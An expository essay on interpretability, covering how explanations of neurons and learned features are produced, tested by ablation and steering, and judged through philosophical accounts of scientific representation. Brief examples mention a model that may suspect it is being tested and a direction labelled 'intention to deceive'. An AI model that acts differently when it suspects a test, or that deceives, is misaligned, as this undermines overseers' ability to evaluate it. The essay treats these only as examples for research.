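# Reasoning about an AI system from explanations of its internal units, and how to test whether it works

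## Background: internal units, their explanations and reasoning from a stand-in

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often study one component at a time and explain what it does in a phrase, a paragraph or a small program. Other people then reason from that explanation, because the network itself is far too large to follow. If the explanation is "mentions of Texas", a reader will expect the component to become active on a question about Dallas, and may also expect that switching it off will change the network's answer.

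### Networks, neurons and learned features

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in stages. The input arrives as a list of numbers, and each stage, or layer, turns the list from the layer before it into a new one. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one number in that list. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples, so even the people who built a network do not know in advance what a given neuron does.

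A toy network in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is small enough to work through on paper. It takes three numbers between 0 and 4 and sorts them into one of two classes. Between input and output sit two neurons, with activations

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3).$$

The output is class 1 if $h_1$ is at least $4h_2$, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 3, 1), $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$. Since 3 is less than $4 \times 1$, the output is class 2.

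Language models, which continue a text by predicting its next token (a word or word fragment), work on the same principle with much longer lists. An activation vector is the whole list of activations in one layer at one point in the text, and it can have thousands of entries. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can read each number exactly, repeat any computation and overwrite any value. Few sciences have such access to what they study. But a complete record of the arithmetic does not show what the arithmetic is for.

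Single neurons are often hard to explain because many of them become active on several unrelated kinds of input. According to a widely held hypothesis, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, networks store information along directions that span many neurons. A direction is a fixed set of weights for combining the activations in a layer, and a layer has room for many more nearly separate directions than it has neurons.

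A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains the idea by starting with an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to convert its input into an internal code and then rebuild the input from that code. Training penalises the sparse version when too many entries of the code are active at once, so it has to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a learned feature. People name the features after training, and the inputs that activate a feature often share a recognisable theme. However, the training objective rewards only good reconstruction from few directions, whether or not people can interpret those directions.

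Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, found "feature" used for neurons, directions, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary and nodes in a circuit. To avoid choosing among these meanings, we use the neutral word *unit* for any part of a network that has its own explanation, up to and including a whole activation vector.

### What an explanation of a unit looks like

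The most common kind of explanation is a short description of the inputs that activate the unit. A person or a language model reads the passages on which the unit was most active and writes down what they have in common. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) describes one neuron as activating when the "#" symbol appears in comments in Python code. Many such descriptions exist. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for browsing units, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

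An explanation can also be free text that a language model generates from a single activation vector, as in natural-language autoencoders. Unlike a neuron's description, which is supposed to hold for every input, such text is about the state of one layer at one moment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and took the activation vector at the line break. The text generated from that vector described playful verse, probably about a rabbit, and the second line did end in "rabbit". The text also mentioned wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that such texts can be wrong and recommends reading them for recurring themes.

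Finally, an explanation can itself be a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "runnable" if it is detailed enough that someone could turn it into working code. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) contains a very small example. It studied the learned features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Many of these features closely matched a single neuron, and a one-line rule predicts that such a feature is active wherever the neuron's activation passes a cut-off. Given one token on which the feature is active and one on which it is not, the neuron's activation puts the two in the right order at least 97.7% of the time for the median feature. This is a strong result for ordinary text, but it doesn't show what would happen to the feature if someone changed the neuron's activation directly.

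Runnable explanations can be far larger. Researchers sometimes train a more readable network, called a replacement model, to imitate the original, and then trace a computation through it. In one example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the trace showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". Such a trace directly explains the replacement, and it holds for the original only if the replacement closely imitates both the original's internal computation and its outputs.

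### Reasoning from a stand-in

The philosopher Chris Swoyer introduced the term *surrogative reasoning* in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991) for examining one thing to draw conclusions about another. The thing examined is the vehicle, and the thing the conclusions are about is the target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), a doctor studies an X-ray picture to learn about a patient's bones. Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* uses the map of the London Underground, from which passengers work out which trains to take. Passengers can reason the same way from an old map but will sometimes go to the wrong platform, so a vehicle can support reasoning about its target even when some of the conclusions are false.

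When a reader uses an explanation of an internal unit to reason about a network, the explanation is the vehicle and the network is the target. From the description of the neuron for "#" in Python comments, a reader might want to conclude whether the neuron will be active on a new file, whether it would become inactive if someone deleted the comments, and whether the network would write fewer comments with the neuron switched off. The description bears directly on the first two questions but not on the third, because it lists what turns the neuron on and leaves out what the neuron does to the rest of the network. A reader who answers the third question anyway has added an assumption, which is easy to do without noticing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes to make such matters explicit by treating every explanation as a simplified model of the network and judging it by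 its answers to a stated set of questions. A question about the network that has a checkable answer is called a query.

The word "representation" has two uses that are easy to confuse here. Philosophers of mind apply it to states inside a system whose function is to carry information about the outside world and so guide behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers who speak of features are talking about representations in this sense. On this view, the Texas feature is a state inside the model that stands for Texas. The label "Texas" is a representation in the other sense, because it stands for the feature. Either can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a network might represent Houston as the capital of Texas, and a researcher's label might describe that mistaken state perfectly. Williams and colleagues also call the internal state a "vehicle", whereas in surrogative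 reasoning from an explanation, the vehicle is the explanation.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval makes the same distinction from the point of view of scientists who train a network on data about proteins or the weather. These scientists want to learn about proteins or the weather, and Kieval argues that interpretability methods do not necessarily help them, because those methods aim to explain the activity of the network. People who use explanations of internal units do want to understand that activity, so their question is how well the explanation represents the network, regardless of what the network represents.

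### Observational, interventional and counterfactual queries

The standard classification of queries, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts them by what it takes to answer them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates it with everyday examples. Observation alone is enough to answer an observational query, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. An interventional query concerns the result of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. A counterfactual query concerns what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away anyway.

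Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, using the example of refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request. An observational query is about whether certain activations tend to accompany refusals. It concerns $P(y \mid h)$, the probability of output $y$ among cases where the activations happen to be $h$. An interventional query concerns $P(y \mid do(h))$, the probability of $y$ when the researcher sets the activations to $h$. A counterfactual query is about one prompt that the model answered when it should have refused, and whether a different activation would have made the model refuse that same prompt.

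Good answers to observational queries do not guarantee good answers to interventional ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a minimal network. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The value of A predicts the output perfectly. But when the input is 1, forcing A to 0 leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1. Large networks also have this kind of redundancy, and removing a component that seems important sometimes changes nothing.

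Researchers do not always distinguish the kinds in their wording. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported, for instance when a paper used "encodes" to describe only a correlation. They acknowledge that the count depends on how strictly one reads such verbs.

### Ways of intervening

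The toy network illustrates the basic interventions. Given the input (1, 3, 1), it produced activations of 3 and 1 and answered class 2.

The simplest intervention is to edit the input, which for a language model means changing the prompt. If the first number changes from 1 to 2, the activations become 5 and 0 and the answer changes to class 1. Ablating a unit means removing its contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. With the second neuron set to zero, the comparison is 3 against 0, and the answer is also class 1.

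For an interchange, the researcher runs the network on another input, records an activation and inserts it into the original run. On the input (4, 0, 0), the first neuron's activation is 8, and replacing the original 3 with this 8 produces class 1. Steering adds a chosen amount to the activations along some direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Adding 2 to the first neuron's activation gives 5 against 4, which again produces class 1.

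The same operations work on language models, and researchers can combine them. In the Dallas example, researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model by editing the generated text. They changed its references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, converted both versions back into activation vectors, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations at the line break. The model then stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit" and often ended it on "mouse".

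### Rerunning the network

Each change to the toy network answers a counterfactual query about what the output for (1, 3, 1) would have been if one thing had been different. Such queries are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from a patient who took it for a headache. Pearl's general method is to infer all the background circumstances of the case from what happened, make the change, and work out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. The first step is usually the difficult one. In a deterministic network, one whose output involves no chance, the background circumstances are the weights and the input. The researcher already has both, so they only need to make the change and run the network again.

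Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the query is what it would have produced if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They hold that inserting the activations is not sufficient by itself, because a counterfactual also requires a causal model of how everything else would have responded. For a query this specific, the network's own computation is that causal model, so rerunning the network with the inserted activations gives the answer, though only for that prompt. Their caution matters more when the query concerns a concept. "What if the model had not suspected that this was a test?" does not specify which activations to change or which to hold constant, so two researchers could make different changes and get different answers.

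When a language model writes a reply, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at a temperature of zero the behaviour is at least approximately deterministic. At higher settings the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so comparing one run before a change with one run after it proves very little. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for running the model many times on the changed prompt and estimating how often each output occurs. For an ablation, the result might be that refusals fell from 80 runs in 100 to 30. The result of steering towards "mouse" is also a frequency, since it succeeded only about half the time. Counting works best where few outputs are possible,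 as with yes-or-no questions. Longer replies first have to be sorted into categories, such as refusal and compliance.

Some researchers want to know how an individual reply would have changed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an observed reply does not determine what the model would have written to a different prompt unless one also describes how the random draw picks each token. Both this paper and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treat the random numbers behind the draw as part of the causal model and reuse them in the changed run. Beckers objects that the particular method favors replies close to the original, which suits some purposes but not others, and that it requires access to the sampling procedure. Rates are the natural measure for testing explanations of internal units, because an explanation of a neuron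 or a feature contains no information about the random draw and can predict at most how often a sampled reply will occur.

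## Naming, informing and being right: three ways an explanation can represent a network

When a researcher writes "Texas" beside a feature in a diagram, the word names the feature. Readers usually also treat the word as information and expect the feature to be active on certain texts, which may or may not be right. Philosophers of science developed separate terms for naming, informing and being right when they studied maps and scientific models. These terms apply fairly well to explanations of networks, although one part of the theory fits badly when a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

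### Standing for a target and informing about it

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Mauricio Suárez set two conditions a model must meet to represent something. Its "representational force" must point to the target, which Contessa takes to mean that someone uses the model to stand for the target. Competent and informed people must also be able to use the model to draw specific conclusions about the target. Suárez thinks a general theory shouldn't look for anything deeper that would make these two conditions sufficient. His account therefore doesn't explain why people can learn about one thing by examining another, and Contessa set out to explain this.

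People can make one thing stand for another just by declaring that it does. In an example from Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, someone at dinner declares that the salt shaker represents Madagascar. Nobody can learn about Madagascar by looking at the shaker unless the diners agree on more than this. If they also let the pepper mill stand for Mozambique, and let right and left on the table stand for east and west, then a shaker to the right of the mill suggests that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique.

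Contessa separates three things that people call representation, using the London Underground as an example. The Underground's logo denotes the network, meaning that it stands for the network by convention, but it doesn't help a passenger get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. The map also denotes the network, and a passenger can use it to work out a route. This makes the map an epistemic representation, which is something a user can draw valid inferences from about the target, whether or not those inferences are true.

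A map from the 1930s is also an epistemic representation of today's network. It has no line between Euston and Oxford Circus, so a passenger who relied on it would conclude that no direct train connects them. The current map shows the Victoria line connecting them. Contessa therefore calls the current map a faithful representation of today's network and the old map only a partially faithful one. The old map is, however, a faithful representation of the 1930s network.

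An epistemic representation is always a representation for somebody. The map is one for anyone who could draw conclusions from it, even someone who never takes a train. A representation can also be faithful without being complete. The current map omits the layout of the stations and the distances between them, but Contessa assumes that it is completely faithful because its users draw no conclusions about either from it.

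Representation is distinct from faithfulness because an explanation can represent a network and still be wrong about it. An older family of theories, in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Swoyer's work on surrogative reasoning, holds that a vehicle represents its target by sharing its structure. On the simplest theory of this kind, a map whose structure differed from the network's would not represent the network at all, so it could not be a wrong map of it. On Contessa's account, a vehicle has to represent a target before it can misrepresent it. Likewise, a mistaken description of a neuron is still a description of that neuron, which is why researchers can find out that it is mistaken.

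### From an interpretation to rules of inference

According to Contessa, passengers can reason from the map because they interpret it in terms of the network. The usual kind of interpretation, which Contessa calls analytic, begins with the user picking out what is relevant on each side. In the vehicle, there is a set of objects $\Omega^V$, a set of properties and relations $P^V$ and a set of functions $\Phi^V$. The target has the corresponding sets $\Omega^T$, $P^T$ and $\Phi^T$. A user adopts an analytic interpretation by doing four things:

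1. taking the vehicle as a whole to denote the target;
2. pairing every object in $\Omega^V$ with exactly one object in $\Omega^T$, so that no object on either side is left over;
3. pairing the properties and relations in $P^V$ and $P^T$ in the same way, always matching a relation with one that holds between the same number of objects;
4. pairing the functions in $\Phi^V$ and $\Phi^T$ in the same way.

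On the Underground map, circles and coloured tabs stand for stations, and a light blue line between two of them stands for a direct service on the Victoria line.

Three rules of inference follow from such a pairing. If the object $o_i^V$ denotes $o_i^T$, and likewise for the other objects, for the relation $R$ and for the function $F$, then it is valid to infer that

$$o_i^T \text{ is in the target} \iff o_i^V \text{ is in the vehicle},$$

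$$R^T(o_1^T, \dots, o_n^T) \iff R^V(o_1^V, \dots, o_n^V),$$

$$F^T(o_1^T, \dots, o_n^T) = o_i^T \iff F^V(o_1^V, \dots, o_n^V) = o_i^V.$$

The rule for objects lets a passenger conclude that there is a Holborn station, because a circle on the map is marked "Holborn", and that London has no station called Louvre Rivoli, because that name doesn't appear on the map. Under the rule for relations, a coloured line between Holborn and Bethnal Green means a direct train runs between them, and the lack of a line between Holborn and Highbury & Islington means none does.

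An inference is valid, for a given user and interpretation, if it follows one of these rules. It is sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. A vehicle is completely faithful if all valid inferences from it are sound, partially faithful if some are, and completely unfaithful if none are. It misrepresents its target if at least one valid inference from it is unsound.

Because the rules run in both directions, we can also draw conclusions from what is missing from the vehicle. With the old map, these are the conclusions that are most often wrong. Someone who knows that new lines have opened since the 1930s can stop drawing conclusions from missing lines and keep using the map for other purposes, even though those conclusions are still valid under the standard interpretation.

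Contessa's scientific example comes from early atomic physics. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, positive charge is spread evenly through the whole volume. A valid inference from this model is that atoms in a thin gold foil will never deflect fast, positively charged particles through a large angle. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that about one particle in 20,000 bounced off at an average angle of 90 degrees, so the inference was unsound. Ernest Rutherford's model, which places nearly all the mass and all the positive charge in a small nucleus, leads to the correct conclusion.

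### Reading a neuron's label

Contessa wrote about maps, portraits and scientific models, so the application to neurons is our own. A bare name such as "neuron 431" denotes the neuron that is active on the "#" symbol in Python comments, but nobody can infer from the name what the neuron will do. The words "# in Python comments" may also only denote the neuron if a researcher just uses them to keep track of which neuron is which, as people use the name "Mill Lane" without expecting to find a mill there.

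The label becomes informative once a reader adopts an interpretation. A natural one takes the tokens of a text as the objects and pairs each token with the corresponding position in the network's run. Fitting the description stands for having an activation above some cut-off. By the rule for relations, the neuron is then active at a token if and only if the token fits the description. The reader may conclude that the neuron will be active on the "#" in a new Python file, and may equally conclude that it will be inactive on the "#" of a hashtag and on every other token that doesn't fit the description. Someone who wrote the label after reading only the passages with the highest activations has a lot of evidence for the positive conclusions and very little for the negative ones.

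This interpretation doesn't pair any part of the description with the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, so any inference about switching the neuron off is invalid, even if its conclusion happens to be true. To make such an inference valid, the reader would have to add a phrase about the neuron's effect to the description and pair that phrase with something measurable in the output. The longer description would support more conclusions, and more of them could be false.

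Soundness depends on the network. If the neuron is active on hashtags, readers can't change that by agreeing otherwise. But readers have some influence over how faithful a label is, because they choose the cut-off above which an activation counts as active. A label that fits badly with a cut-off of zero may fit well when only strong activations count.

The rule for functions is the one that matters most for runnable explanations. For example, the formula $2x_1 + x_3$ is a complete explanation of what the first neuron in the toy network computes. For inputs between 0 and 4, every value that a reader calculates with it is the neuron's actual activation. If the inputs could be negative, some of these inferences would be unsound, because the neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. Whether an explanation is faithful can therefore depend on the range of inputs its users have in mind.

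Contessa says that faithfulness comes in degrees but does not propose a way to measure it, and counting correct inferences can give a neuron's label a high score even when the label is wrong. Suppose that a text has 1,000 tokens, the neuron is active on 10 of them, and the label fits 10 others. The reader will be wrong about those 20 tokens and right about the other 980, where the neuron is inactive and the label doesn't fit, so a label that belongs to some other neuron would count as 98% faithful. A useful measure has to give more weight to the tokens where the neuron is active or the label fits.

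### A neuron that responds to several unrelated things

The one-to-one pairing works for stations, but many neurons are active on unrelated kinds of input. Suppose the neuron for "#" in Python comments is also active on cooking times in French recipes. An explanation that lists both has two properties, "comment symbol" and "cooking time", but both stand for the same property of the neuron, being active, so the pairing is no longer one-to-one.

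One repair is to merge the two properties into one, "comment symbol or cooking time". The pairing is then valid, and every prediction of the neuron's activation may be correct. However, the explanation is less useful for inferring the input from the activation, because someone who sees that the neuron is active can no longer infer that the network is processing code.

Another option is to keep the label "# in Python comments" and accept that it is only partially faithful. That may be good enough for someone who works only with Python files, but it is risky for someone who wants to switch the neuron off, because the label doesn't indicate what might happen to the recipes.

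Researchers can also change the unit and label the learned features of a sparse autoencoder instead, hoping that labels and units will again match one to one. But the labels then describe directions in a dictionary that a second network produced, and the original network may not use those directions.

The pairing can also fail in the opposite way, when several neurons share one label. If two neurons both activate on mentions of Texas, "the Texas neuron" doesn't denote either of them.

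### Too weak or too strict

Some strange things count as representations under Contessa's definitions. Contessa imagines someone reinterpreting Rutherford's model of the atom as a model of a hockey puck sliding on a frozen pond, with the electron standing for the puck and the nucleus for the ice. That person can then validly infer that the puck has a negative charge and travels in circles around the ice. A critic might say that this doesn't represent the puck at all, so an account that accepts it must be too weak.

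Contessa accepts the example and asks what the critic thinks is missing. It can't be truth, because a serious scientific model can be wrong in every respect, as Thomson's nearly was, and still be a model of its target. Knowing that all the conclusions are false doesn't seem to disqualify a model either, because a failed model would then stop representing its target on the day someone refuted its last prediction. Users also don't have to believe the conclusions in advance, since scientists may propose a model purely as a source of hypotheses. For Contessa, the only difference is that people could once have learned something from a failed model, whereas nobody expects to learn about hockey from the Rutherford model.

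This seems right to us, but it makes representing a neuron trivial. A phrase picked at random from a book represents the neuron as soon as someone reads it as a description of what activates the neuron. Contessa acknowledges this limit. We can validly infer from the model of an ideal pendulum that the rope of a tyre swing is under the greatest tension when the swing passes through its rest position. The interpretation accounts for the inference but gives no reason to think that a real rope behaves like the one in the model. Contessa leaves that question to a separate theory of faithful representation.

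The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Shech (2015) that Contessa's account is too strict. The pairing seems to require that the relevant objects, properties and relations exist in the target. If so, a model that includes something non-existent cannot misrepresent the target, because there is nothing to pair that part with. The encyclopedia adds that the objection depends on a very strict reading of Contessa, who allows for idle parts. For example, someone can use Aristotle's model of the cosmos to predict where a star will appear without believing that its crystal spheres stand for anything.

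Shech's concern has practical consequences for explaining networks. Suppose a researcher labels a direction "intention to deceive" and the network has no such state. On the strict reading, the label would represent nothing, so it would not be false. Anyone who shares the concern should want the researcher to claim separately that the network has a state of this kind and that the direction is active when the network is in it. Either claim can then be false without making the other meaningless.

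Ducheyne (2012), in *Scientific Representations as Limiting Cases*, uses a photograph of seven runners after a race to renew the objection that Contessa's conditions are too weak. Each runner has a circle of a different colour above them, and the colours run from the longest wavelength for the winner to the shortest for the runner who came last. A viewer can therefore infer that the runner under the green circle finished fourth. The photograph meets all of Contessa's conditions, but Ducheyne denies that it is a scientific representation. He concludes that scientific representation takes more than pairing elements of the representation with elements of its target.

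This is not a very strong refutation, because Contessa meant the account to cover portraits and maps as well as scientific models, and people can learn from the photograph who came fourth. But the example is a good warning about labels. Whoever added the colours already knew the result, so the photograph contains no information that this person lacked. Similarly, if a researcher writes a description to fit certain passages and then checks it on the same passages, the researcher learns nothing new from the agreement.

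In Ducheyne's own proposal, a model is a simplified situation in which some relation holds exactly. The model represents its target scientifically if the relation also holds in the target closely enough for a stated purpose. For instance, astronomers can model the moon as a single body moving in a perfect circle around an empty centre of force. In this model, a line from the centre to the moon sweeps out exactly equal areas in equal times. The sun also attracts the real moon, so the real moon obeys this law only approximately, but that is close enough for many purposes.

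To meet this standard, researchers explaining a network would have to state what they had simplified, how far the network departs from the simplified picture, and what the explanation is for. The one-line rule that predicts a transcoder feature from a single neuron is a good candidate for such an explanation. It would hold exactly in a simplified network where the feature depended only on that neuron, and it holds approximately for many real features, at least for predicting their activity on ordinary text.

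### Making the translation explicit

Reading a property of the target straight off the model often gives the wrong answer, because models simplify. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen deal with this in an account that they call DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a model represents a target if it meets four conditions:

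1. The model denotes the target.
2. The model exemplifies certain properties $P_1, \dots, P_n$, which means that it has them and also draws attention to them. A paint sample exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape.
3. The model comes with a key that associates these properties with properties $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$, which may be the same ones or different.
4. At least one of the properties $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ is then ascribed to the target.

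Frigg and Nguyen's favourite example is the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that two economists built to model an economy. An interpretation matches litres of water to amounts of money in an imaginary economy. A key then translates results about the imaginary economy into claims about a real one, correcting for simplifications where necessary.

A neuron's description needs a key, a rule that states what the description claims about the neuron's activations. Under one key, "mentions of Texas" means that the neuron is active on every mention of Texas and on nothing else. Under another, it means only that the neuron's highest activations fall on mentions of Texas. If a neuron is active on one mention in ten and never on other text, the description is badly wrong under the first key and true under the second. Two researchers using different keys could therefore report opposite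 verdicts on the same description and both be right. When the explanation is a replacement model, the key has to specify which quantities in that model correspond to which activations in the original, and how closely they should match.

DEKI also accounts for explanations of things that do not exist. An engineer's model of a bridge that nobody built is still a bridge-representation, although it does not denote any bridge. Similarly, a description of a mechanism can be intelligible even if no network contains that mechanism.

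But a key can be explicit and still be arbitrary, since someone who reinterprets the atom as a hockey puck could write one out. According to the encyclopedia, Millson and Risjord object that DEKI doesn't separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. Together with Kareem Khalifa, they make justification the centre of their own theory.

### Representation as justified inference

In a paper that is also called *Scientific Representation*, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) turn the usual order of explanation around. Most theories first explain how a model represents its target and then explain the inferences by means of the representation. On their view, a model represents a target if and only if people can justifiably draw conclusions from it that answer questions about the target. Their main example is a pair of equations for a population of prey, $x$, and a population of predators,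 $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta x y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta x y - \gamma y.$$

Mathematically, the equations have a solution in which nothing changes, with $x = \gamma/\delta$ and $y = \alpha/\beta$. The scientific community has to establish up to five things before anyone may conclude that real rabbits and lynxes can coexist in stable numbers. We extend these to neurons in the right-hand column of the table.

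| What needs justifying | Predators and prey | A neuron's description |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The model can answer the question that ecologists are asking. | The description bears on what the reader wants to know, such as what activates the neuron or what happens without it. |
| Characterisation | It is biologically plausible to read $\alpha x$ as the growth of the prey. | "Active" and the words of the description are definite enough to apply to a given token. |
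| Measurement | Fur-trade records are a reliable source of values for the constants. | The recorded activations come from suitable text, and the cut-off is a sensible one. |
| Derivation | Stable populations really do follow from the equations. | The prediction follows from the description and not from an assumption that the reader has added. |
| No defeaters | No known fact overturns the conclusion. | No known fact undermines the prediction, such as other text that activates the neuron. |

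Measurement matters only when the answer depends on particular values, and the conclusion that some stable balance exists doesn't depend on them. Relevance affects everything else, including how much simplification is acceptable. For example, the term $\alpha x$ implies that prey without predators would multiply forever, which is false of every species. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord call such an idealisation harmless if it neither distorts the answers to the relevant questions nor makes the questions impossible to answer.

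The hockey puck fails this test because nobody has any justification for the conclusions drawn from it. A made-up, unchecked description of a neuron fails too. This test is much stricter than Contessa's and closer to what people want when they ask whether an explanation is any good. It still allows for misrepresentation, because justified conclusions can be false.

Critics suspect that the account still relies on denotation, since a scientist who reads $x$ as "the number of rabbits" has surely made $x$ stand for rabbits. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord reply that this step only connects part of the model with some words, and that every theory in the debate relies on words already having meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Sartori (2026) that they struggle to escape the objection. The reply works less well for a neuron's description than for a set of equations.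 The description already consists of words, so it is hard to see how someone could connect it with more words and leave open whether it stands for the neuron.

### How much falsehood an explanation can contain

Philosophers disagree about whether a partly false model can give anyone real understanding. Boyle's law, a standard example, assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small and never collide, yet people use it to understand how gases behave. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends a similar role for very simple models, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, that stand in for a complex machine-learning system.

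One of these models is a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses only the defendant's age and record of failing to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) trained on 64 features.

Páez does not think simple models are valuable because they share the structure of the original system, since different simple models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Páez also denies that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. In the first sense, omitted detail can be put back when better methods become available, as when a physicist who left out air resistance later includes it. But a simple model with all the detail put back would just be the original system. In the second sense, a model keeps the true causes of an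 outcome and drops the rest, so there could not be many equally good versions. Other defenders of simplified models call them idealisations and compare them directly with the gas laws.

For Páez, people show that they understand a system by what they can do. A patient who understands a system for predicting diabetes can work out which changes of habit would lower the predicted risk. The simple model must approximate the original reasonably well, and researchers must test it on its intended users. They often skip this test. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the outcome, included a user study.

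Páez is concerned with stand-ins for whole systems, where the questions are about inputs and outputs. Agreement on outputs is not enough when the questions are about internal units, as the toy network shows. Its condition for class 1 was $h_1 \ge 4h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0, 2x_1 + x_3)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. For inputs between 0 and 4, a single rule gives exactly the same answers:

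$$\text{class 1 if } 6x_1 + 5x_3 \ge 4x_2, \text{ and class 2 otherwise.}$$

When $h_2$ is positive, this is the network's own condition with the terms rearranged. When $h_2$ is zero, $x_2$ is no larger than $x_1 + x_3$, so both the network and the rule give class 1.

The rule is simple and matches the network's output on every input, so by Páez's standard it is an excellent stand-in. Suppose a reader takes $6x_1 + 5x_3$ to stand for the first neuron and $4x_2$ for the second, and asks what the network would answer for the input (2, 3, 1) with the first neuron set to zero. According to the rule, the comparison is 0 against 12, and the answer is class 2. In the network, the second neuron's activation is already 0 for this input, so the comparison is 0 against 0, and the answer is class 1. The inference is valid under the reader's interpretation but unsound, even though the rule makes no mistakes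 about outputs.

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) want explanations to yield predictions that could turn out wrong, so that tests can rule out one explanation in favour of another. Their example is scurvy. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons in 1797, after the surgeon James Lind had shown that they worked, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes did not work well, which counted against the explanation that any citrus juice cures scurvy. The failures made sense once chemists had identified vitamin C, which fresh lemons contain in sufficient quantity.

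Boge and Mosig borrow a formula for how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a piece of evidence $e$, given background evidence $B$:

$$\mathcal{E}(e, H \mid B) = \frac{P(H \mid e, B) - P(H \mid \neg e, B)}{P(H \mid e, B) + P(H \mid \neg e, B)}.$$

The value is 1 if $H$ explains the evidence perfectly, 0 if the evidence is irrelevant to $H$, and −1 if $H$ would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence. A good test checks for evidence whose presence one hypothesis explains and whose absence its rival explains.

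Suppose that two explanations of a neuron are equally likely at the start. Either the neuron responds to Texas, or it responds to any southern US state. Both predict with a probability of 95% that it will be active on "Houston". Whether or not it is active, the probability of the Texas explanation stays at 50%, so the formula gives 0. Other cities in Texas would not help either, because both explanations make the same predictions for them. The word "Alabama" is more useful. Suppose that the neuron has a 95% chance of staying inactive on it under the Texas explanation and a 5% chance under the other. The probability of the Texas explanation then rises to 95% if the neuron stays inactive and drops to 5% if it is active, and the formula gives (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

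Boge and Mosig describe a real test of the same kind. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tumours and produced maps of the image regions that most influenced its answers. The regions looked like cancerous tissue, but the network might have been responding only to bright pixels. The researchers therefore stained the tissue samples to find the tumours independently, and the results agreed with the maps. Boge and Mosig are less impressed by maps from another network. Those maps matched what doctors already knew about the mechanism behind certain tumours, but researchers had used that knowledge to interpret them, so the match could not test the explanation.

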